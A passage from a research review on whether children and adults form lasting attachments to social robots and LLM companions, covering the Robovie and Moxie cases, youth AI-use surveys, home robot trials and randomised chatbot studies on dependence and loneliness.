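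| Robovie should get paid for teaching all day | 50 | 50 | 24 |
| Robovie should be allowed to vote in US presidential elections | 53 | 27 | 20 |
| A person cannot own Robovie | 13 | 20 | 10 |

Overall, 54% of the children said it was wrong to put Robovie in the closet, while 98% said this about a person and none said it about a broom. Kahn and colleagues also used a stricter test, which counted an answer as a moral judgment only if the child said that the act was wrong, that it would still be wrong in a country where people did it all the time, and that it was wrong because it was unfair or harmful. By this standard, 31% made a moral judgment about Robovie and 74% about a person. Many children thus thought people should treat Robovie fairly and spare its feelings, but few thought it had a right to freedom.

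The children had known Robovie for only 15 minutes, so their sympathy can't be evidence of a lasting bond. Every child also heard Robovie say how it felt, so the experiment can't show how many would have objected if it had gone without complaint. Just over half said they might go to Robovie for comfort, which sounds like attachment, but they were answering a hypothetical question. During the scene, 58% looked toward the first experimenter, though perhaps only to see how she would react.

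A child who cries after losing a robot may therefore be crying for the robot itself. This possibility affects how to interpret the best-known case of children losing a robot companion.

### When Moxie was due to go offline

Luka's basic functions kept working after its maker stopped updating the software, but Moxie needed a constant connection to its maker's servers. The company Embodied released Moxie in 2020 to help children practise social and emotional skills. The robot used an AI model to chat with children about their lives, which makes it an LLM companion in a robot's body and closer to today's AI toys than Robovie or Luka. According to Gizmodo's *Moxie's $799 Robot Companion for Children Is Going to Die*, Embodied said in late 2024 that it could no longer stay in business after an expected funding round fell through.

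*'I love you… goodbye'* (DeGeurin, 2024), a December report in Popular Science, described social media filling with videos of confused, crying children saying goodbye to Moxie, Embodied's robot. In some videos, adults were crying too. Some customers angrily demanded refunds. According to Aftermath, Embodied gave parents a letter to help them explain the shutdown to their children.

CCCB Lab's *Technogrief* describes a video in which a father tells his daughter that the company behind her robot, Moxie, has run out of money. He says somebody might buy the company and make Moxie work again, but for now she should play with the robot as much as she can. The girl was already grieving, although Moxie still worked.

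These videos show that some children were very sad about losing Moxie, but not how common this was. Parents chose what to film and post, and they were probably less likely to share a video of a child who didn't seem upset. The adults' distress may also have affected the children. Children saying goodbye to a working robot are still in contact with it, so the videos provide little evidence about whether a bond lasts after a child stops using a robot.

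Two studies have since examined the shutdown. In *Rip Moxie*, Cagiltay, Jonas and colleagues (2026) analysed Embodied's public messages and users' online reactions. They found that the company offered no structured farewell, which left parents to handle the emotional and technical problems and explain what was happening. In *I don't Want You to Die*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) asked 72 people in the United States who was responsible for the children's suffering. Participants thought the company, parents, developers and government shared the responsibility. Neither study followed the children.

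Moxie may not have disappeared for good. An editor's note on a January 2025 reprint of DeGeurin's article points to an Ars Technica report on a possible open-source restoration, which could let the robots work without Embodied. If some families did get their robot back, their children lost it only temporarily. Whether those children started using Moxie again would be better evidence about the bond than a tearful farewell is.

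### Was it attachment, and did it do harm?

There is good evidence that fondness outlasted regular use among the Luka families, though they were an unusually willing group. The Moxie videos show that some children are sad, even very sad, at the prospect of parting from the robot. Neither fondness nor sadness is enough to show attachment. Ella would take Luka to her room in the dark, which resembles using it as a safe haven, but the account comes from her mother, and a speaker playing the same stories might have comforted her just as well. Ethan was distressed when Luka stopped, but he may have been worried about the robot's welfare. No child in these studies clearly both sought comfort from one particular robot and was distressed at being without it.

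Zhao and McEwen nevertheless write that children in ten of the families appeared to form an attachment to Luka, treating it as either an attachment figure or a transitional object. A transitional object, such as a favourite blanket, comforts a young child during separations, and the child normally outgrows it. Many people keep such objects for years without needing them, which describes most of the Luka families better than attachment does.

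After a shutdown like Moxie's, researchers could test for attachment by visiting families over the following weeks and asking whether the child looks for the robot when hurt or frightened, and whether a parent or another toy can comfort the child instead. They could also offer an identical robot with no memory of the child. A child who missed the games would probably accept it, but one who missed that particular companion might not.

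How a child loses a robot may matter as much as how fond the child is of it. Khan and Blagrove point out that when a company closes a service, every user loses the companion at once, without the gradual reduction in contact that often softens other losses. They describe reactions comparable to bereavement. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) found in online companion forums that users' responses depended partly on whether they thought the loss was final. Moxie's owners had some warning and could hope for a rescue. The Luka children had years to lose interest at their own pace, which may help explain why most of them remained fond of the robot without much sign of distress.

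The crying children were upset, but nobody in these studies measured lasting harm, such as weeks of poor sleep or withdrawal from friends, so we don't know whether there was any. Children also grieve for pets, and few people would conclude that the pet had been bad for them. Data on what happens when children form relationships with AI are scarce, according to Shah and Murphy-Reuter's *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships* (2026).

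The risk may be greater for children who rely on a robot for help as well as company. Longreads (2026) summarises Sara Harrison's MIT Technology Review feature on robot companions as therapy for autistic and other neurodivergent children. A robot can be a patient partner for these children at any hour. If such a robot shuts down, the child may lose both a friend and a way to practise social skills. The autistic child took about a week to adapt to losing a home robot, which is encouraging, but this is only one case, and the researchers had planned for some families to give the robot back.

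## How are children using LLM companions, toys and robots?

Moxie is a robot built for children with an AI model inside it, but most children who use AI today use it on their own phone, tablet or computer. The tool they name most often is ChatGPT, which is not marketed as a companion. In surveys from 2025 and 2026, the share of children who had used an AI companion ranged from 8% to 72%.

### Why the estimates differ so much

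Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) surveyed 1,060 US teenagers aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025. It counted apps such as Character.AI and Replika as companions, along with sites like ChatGPT or Claude if the teenager used them as companions, but not homework helpers or voice assistants that just answer questions. It found that 72% had used a companion at least once and 52% did so a few times a month or more. CSBA's summary of the survey, *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*, puts daily use at 13%. Robb's *AI Companions* reports that 33% of the teenagers used companions for social interaction and relationships, which is fewer than half of those who had tried one.

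The 8% comes from *Talking to machines* (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17, conducted for Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, in February and March 2026. The children picked out the tools they had used, and the researchers sorted these by how companies market them. Character.AI, Anima AI and Chai counted as companions, while ChatGPT and Gemini counted as assistants. By this definition, 8% of the children had used a companion and 78% an assistant.

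A teenager who confides in ChatGPT every night could therefore count as a companion user in the American survey but not in the Australian one. This difference in definition probably explains most of the gap, although the children's ages also differed. The 72% also includes teenagers who tried a companion once, and the 8% may be too low because some children may have hidden their use of companion apps. Herbert and colleagues recruited the children through their parents, from an online panel that was not a random sample.

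How a child uses a chatbot is a better guide to the risk of dependence than how a company markets it. Half of the Australian children who had used an assistant had used it for personal or social reasons, a broad category that includes asking about physical health. But 22% of those who had used either kind of tool had chatted with it about their feelings or challenges, and 12% had told it secrets.

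### Play, advice and emotional support

Children mostly use AI for fun and schoolwork. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 US children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026 about AI of every kind, including image generators and the summaries at the top of search results. Of these children, 86% had used AI, and 24% used it daily. Among those who had used it, 89% used it for entertainment, 85% used it for help with schoolwork, and 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it.

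Other surveys found less emotional use. Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 US teenagers aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025 for *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026). About 64% used chatbots, but only 16% had ever used one for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. A Rithm Project survey, cited in Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026), found that 18% of American teenagers use AI for personal and relational support.

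Ofcom's *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026) reports that 11% of UK children aged 8 to 17 have used AI as someone to talk to or "as a friend". But in Ofcom's full report, the 11% is a share of the 56% of that age group who use AI, which would make it about 6% of all children aged 8 to 17.

The table converts these results into shares of all the children in each survey, so that they are easier to compare.

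| Survey | Children | What they had done | Share of all children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, 2025 | US, 13–17 | Used an AI companion, including a general chatbot used as one | 72% |
| Robb, same survey | US, 13–17 | Used a companion for social interaction and relationships | 33% |
| Common Sense Media, 2026 | US, 9–17 | Discussed feelings or personal problems with any AI | About 32% |
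| Herbert and colleagues | Australia, 10–17 | Chatted with an assistant or companion about feelings or challenges | About 17% |
| Pew Research Center | US, 13–17 | Used a chatbot for emotional support or advice | 12% |
| Herbert and colleagues | Australia, 10–17 | Used an app marketed as a companion | 8% |
| Ofcom | UK, 8–17 | Used AI as someone to talk to or as a friend | About 6% |

The wording probably accounts for much of the difference between 12% and 32%. Pew asked teenagers whether they had ever used a chatbot for emotional support or advice. Common Sense Media asked how often they used AI to discuss feelings or personal problems, with answers going down to "less than once a month". A girl who once asked ChatGPT what to do after a row with a friend might say no to Pew and "less than once a month" to Common Sense Media. Only 13% of the AI users in the 2026 survey discussed their feelings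 with AI at least once a week, including 5% who did so daily.

Older children were more likely to have discussed their feelings with AI, with 48% of users aged 16 and 17 having done so, compared with 29% of those aged 9 to 12. According to eSafety's *From homework to heartache*, younger Australian children leaned more towards entertainment, curiosity and chatting, while teenagers increasingly asked for advice.

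Common Sense Media asked children whom they would talk to first about their feelings or personal problems, and only 5% chose an AI chatbot, while 56% chose a trusted adult and 32% a friend. But among children who rated their happiness at 6 or lower out of 10, 16% chose the chatbot, compared with 2% of those who rated it at 9 or 10.

### Signs of dependence in the surveys

Common Sense Media's 2026 survey comes closest of these to measuring dependence. The organization asked children who use AI how hard it would be to stop using it for a month. Twenty percent said it would be somewhat or very hard, including 4% who said very hard. Among daily users, 42% expected it to be hard and 11% very hard.

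These answers are hard to interpret because they cover every use of AI. A boy who relies on ChatGPT for his essays would find a month without it difficult even if he has never told it anything personal. The children were also guessing, since they had not tried to stop.

Common Sense Media also asked whether children struggled to start or finish homework without AI, and whether they sometimes felt that AI understood them better than most people do. It counted a positive answer to any of the three questions as a sign of dependency, and 29% of AI users answered at least one positively. This test is too broad, because feeling understood is more like closeness than dependence. A child can feel that a chatbot understands her and still talk to her friends as much as ever.

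The question about feeling understood is still useful for finding children who may be at risk. Overall, 11% of AI users agreed with the statement. Among children who found it hard to make friends, 22% agreed, compared with 8% of those who did not find it hard at all. Loneliness was also more common among daily users, 54% of whom felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of children who used AI less than once a month or never. Common Sense Media points out that one survey cannot show whether AI makes children lonelier or lonely children turn to AI.

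In the Cozmo panel, trouble with other children did not predict which children kept seeing a mind in the robot. Here, trouble making friends is associated with feeling understood by AI. The two findings concern different things, but the robot result should not reassure anyone about chatbots, because a toy that drives around and beeps has little to offer a lonely child who wants to talk.

British and Australian surveys also suggest that some groups of children use chatbots for company more than others do. Internet Matters' *Me Myself AI* (2025) found that 35% of UK children who used chatbots said using one felt like talking to a friend, rising to 50% among vulnerable children. 12% of users talked to a chatbot because they had no one else to speak with. Herbert and colleagues found that children with a disability, especially a diagnosed mental health condition, were more likely than others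 to have used a companion app, as were teenagers who were not heterosexual or were still working out their sexuality.

### A storytelling robot for preschoolers

None of these surveys covers children under 8, and most of their questions are about apps and websites. Companies are also putting chatbots into dolls, action figures and small robots, as NPR's *The Trojan Teddy Bear* (2026) describes. Dana Suskind, a surgeon and professor of paediatrics at the University of Chicago, told NPR that she worries such toys will replace the conversations with adults that young children learn from. The research behind this worry includes studies in which babies learned language much better from a live person than from a screen. A toy that answers back is neither a live person nor a screen, so its effects need to be studied directly.

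In *ELLA*, Antony, Cao and colleagues (2026) lent a talking robot to the families of ten American children aged 4 to 6 for eight days each and observed the children using it at home. The robot, also called ELLA, is small, with an animated face, moving arms and a plush exterior. Parents chose four words for their child to learn and listed the child's interests, and an LLM wrote short stories that combined the two. The researchers checked every story before the robot arrived.

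After each story, ELLA asked whether the child had liked it, then asked about something that had happened in it and invited the child to use the new word. A second LLM interpreted the answers and generated replies and follow-up questions in real time. This made the conversation more flexible than Robovie's or Hero's, but it always returned to the story. ELLA told at most four stories a day, and after the fourth it said it had run out and was "dreaming up" new ones.

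The children spent an average of 1.41 hours each with ELLA over the eight days, with individual totals from half an hour to 2.72 hours. On average, they used it on 5.9 days and heard 13.9 stories. Six-year-old Susan (names are pseudonyms) heard 30 of the 32 stories available to her, while four-year-old George heard four stories on two days. Parents mostly blamed a lack of time for the days without a story.

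In their diaries, parents recorded 34 sessions that they had prompted, 19 that were part of a routine, and only 16 that the child had initiated. The daily cap on stories makes it impossible to tell how much the keenest children would have used ELLA. Some wanted to continue after the day's stories had run out, and one parent suggested letting the robot repeat old ones.

By the end, eight of the nine children who answered the question said they liked or loved the robot ELLA. When a story featured an axolotl, four-year-old Sarah asked ELLA to wait and ran to fetch her own toy axolotl to show it. ELLA treated her silence as thinking time and carried on explaining the word "gumption" while she held up the toy.

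Andrew, also four, was the child who did not like ELLA, because "she doesn't want to talk to me". One day he had asked for another story, but the speech recognition failed and the robot did not provide one. On the last day it had only a goodbye story. Adults would probably have seen a technical fault and a planned ending, but Andrew took both to mean that ELLA did not want to talk to him. A breakdown in conversation can therefore hurt a child as well as bore him.

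Such failures were common in noisy rooms, because ELLA could not tell one speaker from another. It sometimes interrupted, replied too late or treated a correct answer as wrong. Families adapted by moving the robot to a bedroom or hushing siblings, and children learned to speak more slowly and clearly. In early workshops, before the team sped up its replies, children waited about ten seconds for an answer and often lost interest. An LLM can keep generating new things to say, but these children still had trouble getting the robot to understand them, which was one reason children lost interest in earlier robots.

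Some parents noticed that their child's excitement about ELLA slowly declined once the child knew the target words and the structure of the stories, and that sessions began to feel more like a task. ELLA's 320 stories covered 71 themes, but they had similar plots and ended with the same kinds of questions. The Dutch language lessons were similarly repetitive. But the children said about one more word per turn, on average, when they spoke to ELLA in the second half of the week. They may have grown more comfortable with it, or learned to speak in the full sentences that the researchers had recommended.

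### A robot in the family's routine

In *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities*, Xu, Kirkorian and colleagues (2026) lent a robot to ten American families for about a week in May and June 2025. The main participants were children aged 9 to 12. The robot was a Misty II, the same model that listened to children read in the earlier four-week study, but this time it used a commercial LLM to hold conversations.

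Misty's three core activities were taking the child through a checklist before school, asking about the school day, and helping the family plan for the next day. It could also chat about anything from films to history, tell jokes, dance and give spelling tests. The LLM supported conversation in the core activities and in casual chat. Simpler behaviours included reminders, which followed a schedule the parents had filled in, and a short sequence of movements and sounds in response to a pat on the head.

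Xu and colleagues report that use of the robot generally fell as the novelty wore off, but use of the core activities fell less than use of the jokes and dances. In one family, which they consider fairly representative, total use was highest just after the robot arrived, but the main child used the morning checklist every school day and talked about school on three days out of five. Other families said in interviews that they soon stopped using the "fun" features.

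This comparison cannot show whether an LLM slows the decline, because the core activities and the casual chat both depended on one. The more obvious difference is that the core activities had a purpose and a place in the day, and parents encouraged them. In one family, two sisters aged 11 and 9 completed the core activities so consistently, even at weekends, that their usage log would make both look devoted, but one of them compared doing the activities to "cleaning your room".

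Enthusiasm in a trial session was also a poor guide to use at home. After testing an early version of the robot, a nine-year-old girl said that talking to it was "kind of like talking to a regular person" and liked that the conversation could keep going. When her family had the robot for a week, they did only three core activities, and their occasional use of its other features gradually fell.

By contrast, a ten-year-old girl in another family told Misty early in the week that it was her "new best friend" and like a sibling she could talk to, except that it wasn't annoying. She went on to have many more conversations with it. A falling average would hide a child like her. But Robovie's corridor was also busy in the first week, and a week is too short to tell whether she was becoming attached to the robot or still enjoying something new.

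One father who saw his daughter's connection with the robot asked, "What if the robot is there for one year?" Before his family took on a robot for that long, he wanted to know how ending the relationship would affect a child. No other parent in the study raised this concern, and several thought some connection was useful because it made children more willing to listen.

Parents also felt that children told Misty things they did not tell their parents. One father learned from his daughter's conversations with the robot how she had done on a test. She had told him about the fun parts of school instead.

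Xu and colleagues warn that a robot could displace such conversations with parents if it became the child's main outlet. In this trial it may have done the opposite, because parents were often within earshot and learned more about school. Parents don't have that chance to listen when a teenager uses a chatbot on their own phone.

### ChatGPT in a biology class

In *A Humanoid Social Robot as a Teaching Assistant in the Classroom*, Sievers (2025) took Pepper, a 1.2-metre humanoid robot, to a German ninth-grade biology class of about 18 pupils. He connected it to the GPT-4 model behind ChatGPT and gave the model the class's learning material. Pupils left the classroom in groups of four or five and spent about ten minutes discussing topics such as the nervous system with the robot.

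On the last of three visits over several weeks, Sievers collected feedback from 18 pupils aged 14 to 17, all of whom had met the robot Pepper before. Sixteen found learning with it a useful addition to lessons, and the other two partly agreed. They rated its competence at about 24 on a scale from 6 to 30, even though it often failed to understand them. Pepper had trouble distinguishing a pause for thought from the end of a sentence, so a true-or-false quiz worked better than a discussion.

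Some pupils asked why they should not just look things up on their phones, which would be quicker, but Sievers reports that they stayed interested and willing to work with the robot. This is his impression, since he did not track their interest from visit to visit, and the robot would still have been quite new to them after three ten-minute sessions. The pupils also had no real option to do something they would have enjoyed more.

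### How long have researchers followed the same children?

None of the three studies measured dependence. The two home trials lasted about a week each, and the classroom visits gave each pupil roughly half an hour with the robot. Even ELLA's heaviest user spent less than three hours with it, well short of the ten hours after which roboticists once expected people to lose interest. A teenager who talks to a chatbot for half an hour every evening reaches ten hours in less than three weeks. Trials that follow chatbot users for several weeks have mostly involved adults.

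The surveys cover far more children, but each covers them at only one point in time. Common Sense Media plans to repeat its 2026 survey in later years with new groups of children. That will show whether children in general are using AI more, but not whether a girl who confided in a chatbot at 12 still does so at 13. Revealing Reality's *Children's Media Lives* (2026), which now includes a chapter on AI, is part of a project that aims to interview the same UK children every year. These interviews can show how one child's habits change, but a qualitative study cannot estimate how many children change in the same way.

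Children in the home trials might have shown attachment when the researchers took the robots away. Antony and colleagues left each child a photograph of the child with ELLA and a small toy version of the robot. But both teams held their final interviews when they collected the robots, which was too early to learn whether any child asked for the robot the next day.

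## Does attachment to an LLM companion fade or deepen with time?

In studies that followed adults using a chatbot for weeks or months, many participants talked to it because researchers paid them to. Their reactions may differ from children's, but they show which feelings fade when people talk repeatedly to a machine that doesn't run out of responses.

### Chatbots before LLMs

At Tilburg University, Emmelyn Croes and Marjolijn Antheunis asked more than a hundred people, mostly students, to talk every other day for three weeks to Mitsuku, a chatbot whose replies followed rules written by its developer. Over seven conversations, social attraction, intimacy and other signs of a growing relationship declined, much as children's interest in Robovie had.

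By contrast, Skjuve and colleagues interviewed 25 people over 12 weeks about the companion app Replika and found that relationships with it formed gradually, at a pace that varied from person to person. In *A Longitudinal Study of Self-Disclosure in Human–Chatbot Relationships*, they followed 28 people, also for 12 weeks, whose conversations with chatbots ranged from everyday activities to emotional issues.

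These results may not conflict. The students talked to Mitsuku for a study, while people who use a companion app probably want a companion, so the difference could come from the people as easily as from the chatbots.

### Liking a chatbot and wanting it

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it out or keep it going. The two usually go together, but they can diverge, most severely in addiction. A gambler may feel driven to play long after the game has stopped being fun. If the same can happen with a chatbot, a fall in enjoyment is poor evidence that a person could easily give it up.

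Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, looked for such a gap in a four-week randomised trial with 2,028 UK adults. Every weekday, each participant talked for five to ten minutes with Llama 3.1, an LLM. The researchers altered its manner with a steering vector, a set of numbers that they added to or subtracted from the model's internal activity as it produced its replies. Adding the vector made the chatbot warm, so that it joked, expressed emotions, described experiences it had supposedly had and showed an interest in the relationship. Subtracting it made the chatbot cold and formal.

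The trial randomly assigned each participant to one of five settings, from cold to warm. It also randomized whether participants discussed their emotional lives or UK politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Participants rated the chatbot after each conversation and answered questions about their bond with it every Friday.

| Rating, from 0 to 100 | Average lead of warm chatbots over cold ones | Change during the month |
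|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | 7.4 points | Warm fell 0.17 per session; cold rose 0.19 |
| How helpful it was | 0.2 points, not significant | Stable |
| Feeling connected to it and understood by it | 10.3 points | Fell 1.7 per week, faster with warm chatbots |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 points | Rose 1.9 per week, faster with warm chatbots |

Enjoyment of the warm chatbots did fall while one sign of attachment grew, but both changes need a closer look.

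The loss of enjoyment was small. People rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Based on the rates in the table, ratings over those 19 further sessions fell by about 3 points for the warm chatbots and rose by nearly 4 for the cold ones. More than half of the narrowing therefore came from people finding the cold chatbots more engaging over time. Participants also earned a wage and bonuses for turning up, so they had less opportunity to stop taking part than the children in Robovie's corridor.

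Kirk and colleagues measured sadness by asking participants each Friday how far they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". In the first three weeks, the conversations were due to start again on Monday, but in the fourth they were over for good, which in effect changed the question's meaning. This last week drove the growth in sadness. Participants may have noticed what the chatbot meant to them only when they were about to lose it, rather than growing steadily more attached. Children likewise gathered around Robovie again once they knew that it was leaving.

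Kirk and colleagues also let participants spend extra time at the end saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. They reported far more sadness than those who did not (65.6 against 35.9). In a separate study, 1,506 adults talked to the chatbot on a single day, and their odds of saying goodbye were only about half as high. This suggests that the farewells were more than politeness, although people were not randomly assigned to one session or a month of them. People also said goodbye to the coldest chatbot unusually often, and 15.8% of them felt worse afterwards, so a farewell was not always a sign of affection.

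Some participants fit the pattern of wanting without liking much better than others. Kirk and colleagues sorted them by how their ratings moved over the month:

- 45.2% liked the chatbot more and grew sadder at parting from it.
- 23.0% liked it less but grew sadder at parting.
- 18.1% went down on both.
- 13.8% liked it more without growing sadder.

Kirk and colleagues describe the 23% as showing signals of dependency formation. Warm chatbots led to about one additional person showing this pattern for every 23 who had a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, and one for every 11 when the topics were also emotional. Because people were randomly assigned to chatbots, this is stronger evidence than a survey could provide. But "dependency" is a strong word for this pattern, because nobody tested whether these people found it hard to stop or saw less of their friends, and the sadness rating that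 defines the group is the one that jumped in the last week.

Enjoyment and attachment both peaked with a moderately warm chatbot, and the warmest one put people off. The typical model released in 2025 was a little less warm than the one people liked best.

Memory mattered less than the Dutch experiments with Hero might suggest. Participants noticed whether the chatbot remembered them, rating its memory at 83.6 if it had one and 33.0 if it didn't. But memory did not make the chatbot more engaging, and it shifted people's view of it from tool towards friend by only 3 points out of 100, compared with 14 for warmth. Even without a memory, a warm chatbot seemed to remember people better than a cold one did, much as some Dutch children wrongly believed that Nao had remembered them.

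A month with a warm chatbot had no discernible effect on participants' emotional or social health. Conversations briefly lifted their mood, but this effect shrank over the weeks. People who discussed their emotions ended the month in slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. Yet after using a warm chatbot, participants were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, by about 6 points out of 100.

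### Four weeks with ChatGPT

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a trial of similar length with a commercial product. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 981 adults with an average age of 40 used ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of nine groups, which combined three chatbot formats (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with three kinds of conversation. Participants talked about whatever they liked, a set personal topic such as what they were grateful for, or a set impersonal topic such as how history shaped technology.

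Average use hardly changed over the four weeks. But it was only 5.3 minutes a day, barely above the required minimum, so people who had lost interest could not have cut back much without breaking the rules. A few used the chatbot far more than required, up to an average of almost 28 minutes a day.

Most participants showed little sign of dependence. After the first week, the average score was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 that covers distress at separation and a sense of needing the chatbot. But participants who spent more time with ChatGPT scored higher on this scale at the end, even after Fang and colleagues allowed for their earlier scores (regression coefficient 0.10). They also ended up lonelier (0.03), socialised less with other people (−0.05) and reported more compulsive or harmful use (0.04). All four links were statistically significant.

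These are the trial's best-known results, but they do not rest on random assignment. Participants were randomly assigned to type or speak, but they chose whether to stop after five minutes or continue for half an hour. Comparing heavy and light users therefore raises the same doubts as an ordinary survey.

The comparisons between forms of chatbot are more reliable, though not completely. At typical levels of use, people who spoke to ChatGPT ended up less emotionally dependent than people who typed, by 0.07 for the neutral voice and 0.11 for the expressive one. The advantages of voice shrank among heavy users. To get these figures, Fang and colleagues compared people who had spent the same amount of time with the chatbot. But the form of the chatbot affected that time, since people spent an average of 4.4 minutes a day typing and 6.2 talking to the expressive voice. Matching people on time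 therefore loses some of the benefit of random assignment. Someone who typed for ten minutes a day was more unusual in their group than someone who talked for ten minutes, so the two may have differed in other ways.

The two trials appear to disagree about personal conversations. In the ChatGPT trial, people assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier at the end than people who chose their own topics, but less emotionally dependent (−0.06). In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who discussed emotional matters came to rely on the chatbot more than people who discussed politics, by 7 points out of 100 in the first week and 10 in the fourth. Part of the explanation may be how Kirk and colleagues measured reliance. They asked whether people had acted on the chatbot's advice and wished they could discuss problems with it between sessions, and people who discussed politics would have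 had little advice to act on.

Neither trial had a group randomly assigned to go without a chatbot for the whole month. In the ChatGPT trial, average loneliness and time spent with others both fell slightly. Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could have caused both changes.

### Does heavy use make people lonely?

Suppose a survey finds that people who talk to a chatbot for two hours a day are lonelier than people who never do. The chatbot may have taken up evenings they used to spend with friends, or they may have turned to it because they had no one to spend the evening with. A third factor, such as a move to a new city, may also have separated them from their friends and left them with time to fill. Any of these would produce the same correlation, and more than one can be true of the same person.

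Random assignment deals with this by making the groups alike, on average, before anyone uses the chatbot. Two such trials compared a chatbot with another activity. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano had 183 adults either chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for three weeks. At the end, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or relationships. At a follow-up four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026).

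SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes the other trial, which involved nearly 300 first-semester university students. For two weeks, some texted with another first-year student they didn't know, some chatted with a highly supportive AI companion, and some wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted with a person became less lonely.

These trials suggest that a few weeks of moderate use doesn't cure or cause loneliness in most people. They can't rule out harm from heavy use, because ethics committees are unlikely to let researchers assign people to spend four hours a day with a companion. They are also too small to detect an effect that occurs in only a few percent of people. Finally, the participants used a companion because they were assigned to, and lonely people who seek one out may respond differently.

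Surveying the same people repeatedly can give some evidence of whether loneliness leads to chatbot use or the reverse, even without random assignment. Folk and Dunn's *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* used this method with 2,149 adults in four English-speaking countries. People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. Greater social use was also followed by greater isolation. When Folk and Dunn used a broader measure of social connection, only the first link remained. They call their analysis exploratory and urge caution.

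The evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbot use leads to loneliness. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that between 26% and 30% of participants used chatbots socially at any one time. The average frequency of this use did not change significantly over the year, so there was no general loss of interest or escalation. However, only 979 participants completed all four surveys.

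In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 adults who already used Character.AI, a companion app where people talk to invented characters. About a year later, they reached 439 of them again, of whom 108 had stopped using it. Among the 331 who continued, the number who described their relationship with the chatbots in terms of companionship rose from 173 (52%) to 217 (66%).

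People who used the chatbots more intensively than others at the start usually still did a year later. They were also more likely to have continued at all, and each standard deviation of extra intensity nearly doubled the odds of continuing. Using the chatbots mainly for company made no difference to whether a person continued. Because the persistence in intensity is relative to other users, it would appear even if everyone had halved their use.

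A quarter of these users stopped within a year, while most of the children with a Cozmo stopped or used it only on and off within eight weeks. The comparison is biased in the chatbots' favor because the study only included people who had used Character.AI for more than a month, and half had used it for more than a year. It therefore missed anyone who tired of the app in the first few weeks, whereas the Cozmo panel followed all its families from the first day.

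The study may also have lost many of the people who matter most to the question of dependence. For each additional standard deviation of intensity at the start, the odds of returning for the second survey were more than a third lower. Most of those who didn't return had left the recruitment website. Zhang and colleagues corrected statistically for the known differences, but no correction can show what happened to the heaviest users after they left.

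Among those who returned, people who were more engaged with chatbots spent less time with others in person (adjusted correlations of about −0.15), and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. This pattern would fit chatbots displacing time with others, but it would fit just as well if the more engaged users had few friends all along. Zhang and colleagues measured time with others only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether it had fallen since the first.

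Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) similarly reports lower well-being among people with limited social networks who seek emotional support from companions. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a meta-analysis of 21 papers in which more chatbot use was associated with greater loneliness, and vice versa. Chatbot use and loneliness could plausibly reinforce each other in some users, but no study using random assignment has yet shown this.

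### What little is known about teenagers

Researchers have also tested in teenagers whether mental health problems lead to dependence or the reverse, though for AI in general rather than companions. In two surveys of the same 3,843 adolescents, who were 13 on average, the share classed as dependent on AI rose from 17% to 24%. Those with more mental health problems in the first survey tended to be more dependent in the second, but dependence did not predict later mental health problems. Using AI to escape from problems or for social contact helped explain the link, while using it for entertainment or practical tasks did not.

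This suggests that AI use is more a response to teenagers' troubles than a cause of them, which is more reassuring about harm than about dependence. The share who were dependent grew, whereas interest in most classroom robots fell. Part of that growth may reflect the spread of AI. The surveys also covered AI in general, so some of these teenagers may have relied on it only for schoolwork. The analysis used a cross-lagged panel model, in which lasting differences between people can be mistaken for change, as in the Cozmo panel.

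*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, which surveyed slightly older students three times, had mixed results. Students who felt more supported by chatbots tended to become more socially anxious, and socially anxious students tended to become lonelier. But apart from this link through anxiety, feeling supported was associated with slightly less loneliness later on. A chatbot could comfort a shy student and also make it easier for her to avoid the people she is shy around.

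The other evidence on young people comes mainly from one-time surveys. uOttawa researchers surveyed 39,761 Ontario students in grades 4 to 12, in one of the few large surveys to include primary-school children. About 21% had asked a chatbot for help with their feelings or relationships, and these students were much more likely to have serious emotional problems and to feel isolated. In *I am here for you*, adolescents who preferred a chatbot that talked like a friend had weaker relationships with family and peers, and more stress and anxiety, than those who preferred a plainer one. The study covered which style appealed to them and did not follow months of use, so it is better evidence about who is drawn to such chatbots than about how chatbots affect them.

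*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review of recent research, concludes that distress and problematic use may worsen each other in adolescence. It describes the evidence as mostly cross-sectional, meaning that researchers questioned each person only once. The robot studies tracked children's closeness to Hero or Tega from the first week onwards, but none of the reviewed research tracked a teenager's attachment to one companion in this way.

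### Taking the chatbot away

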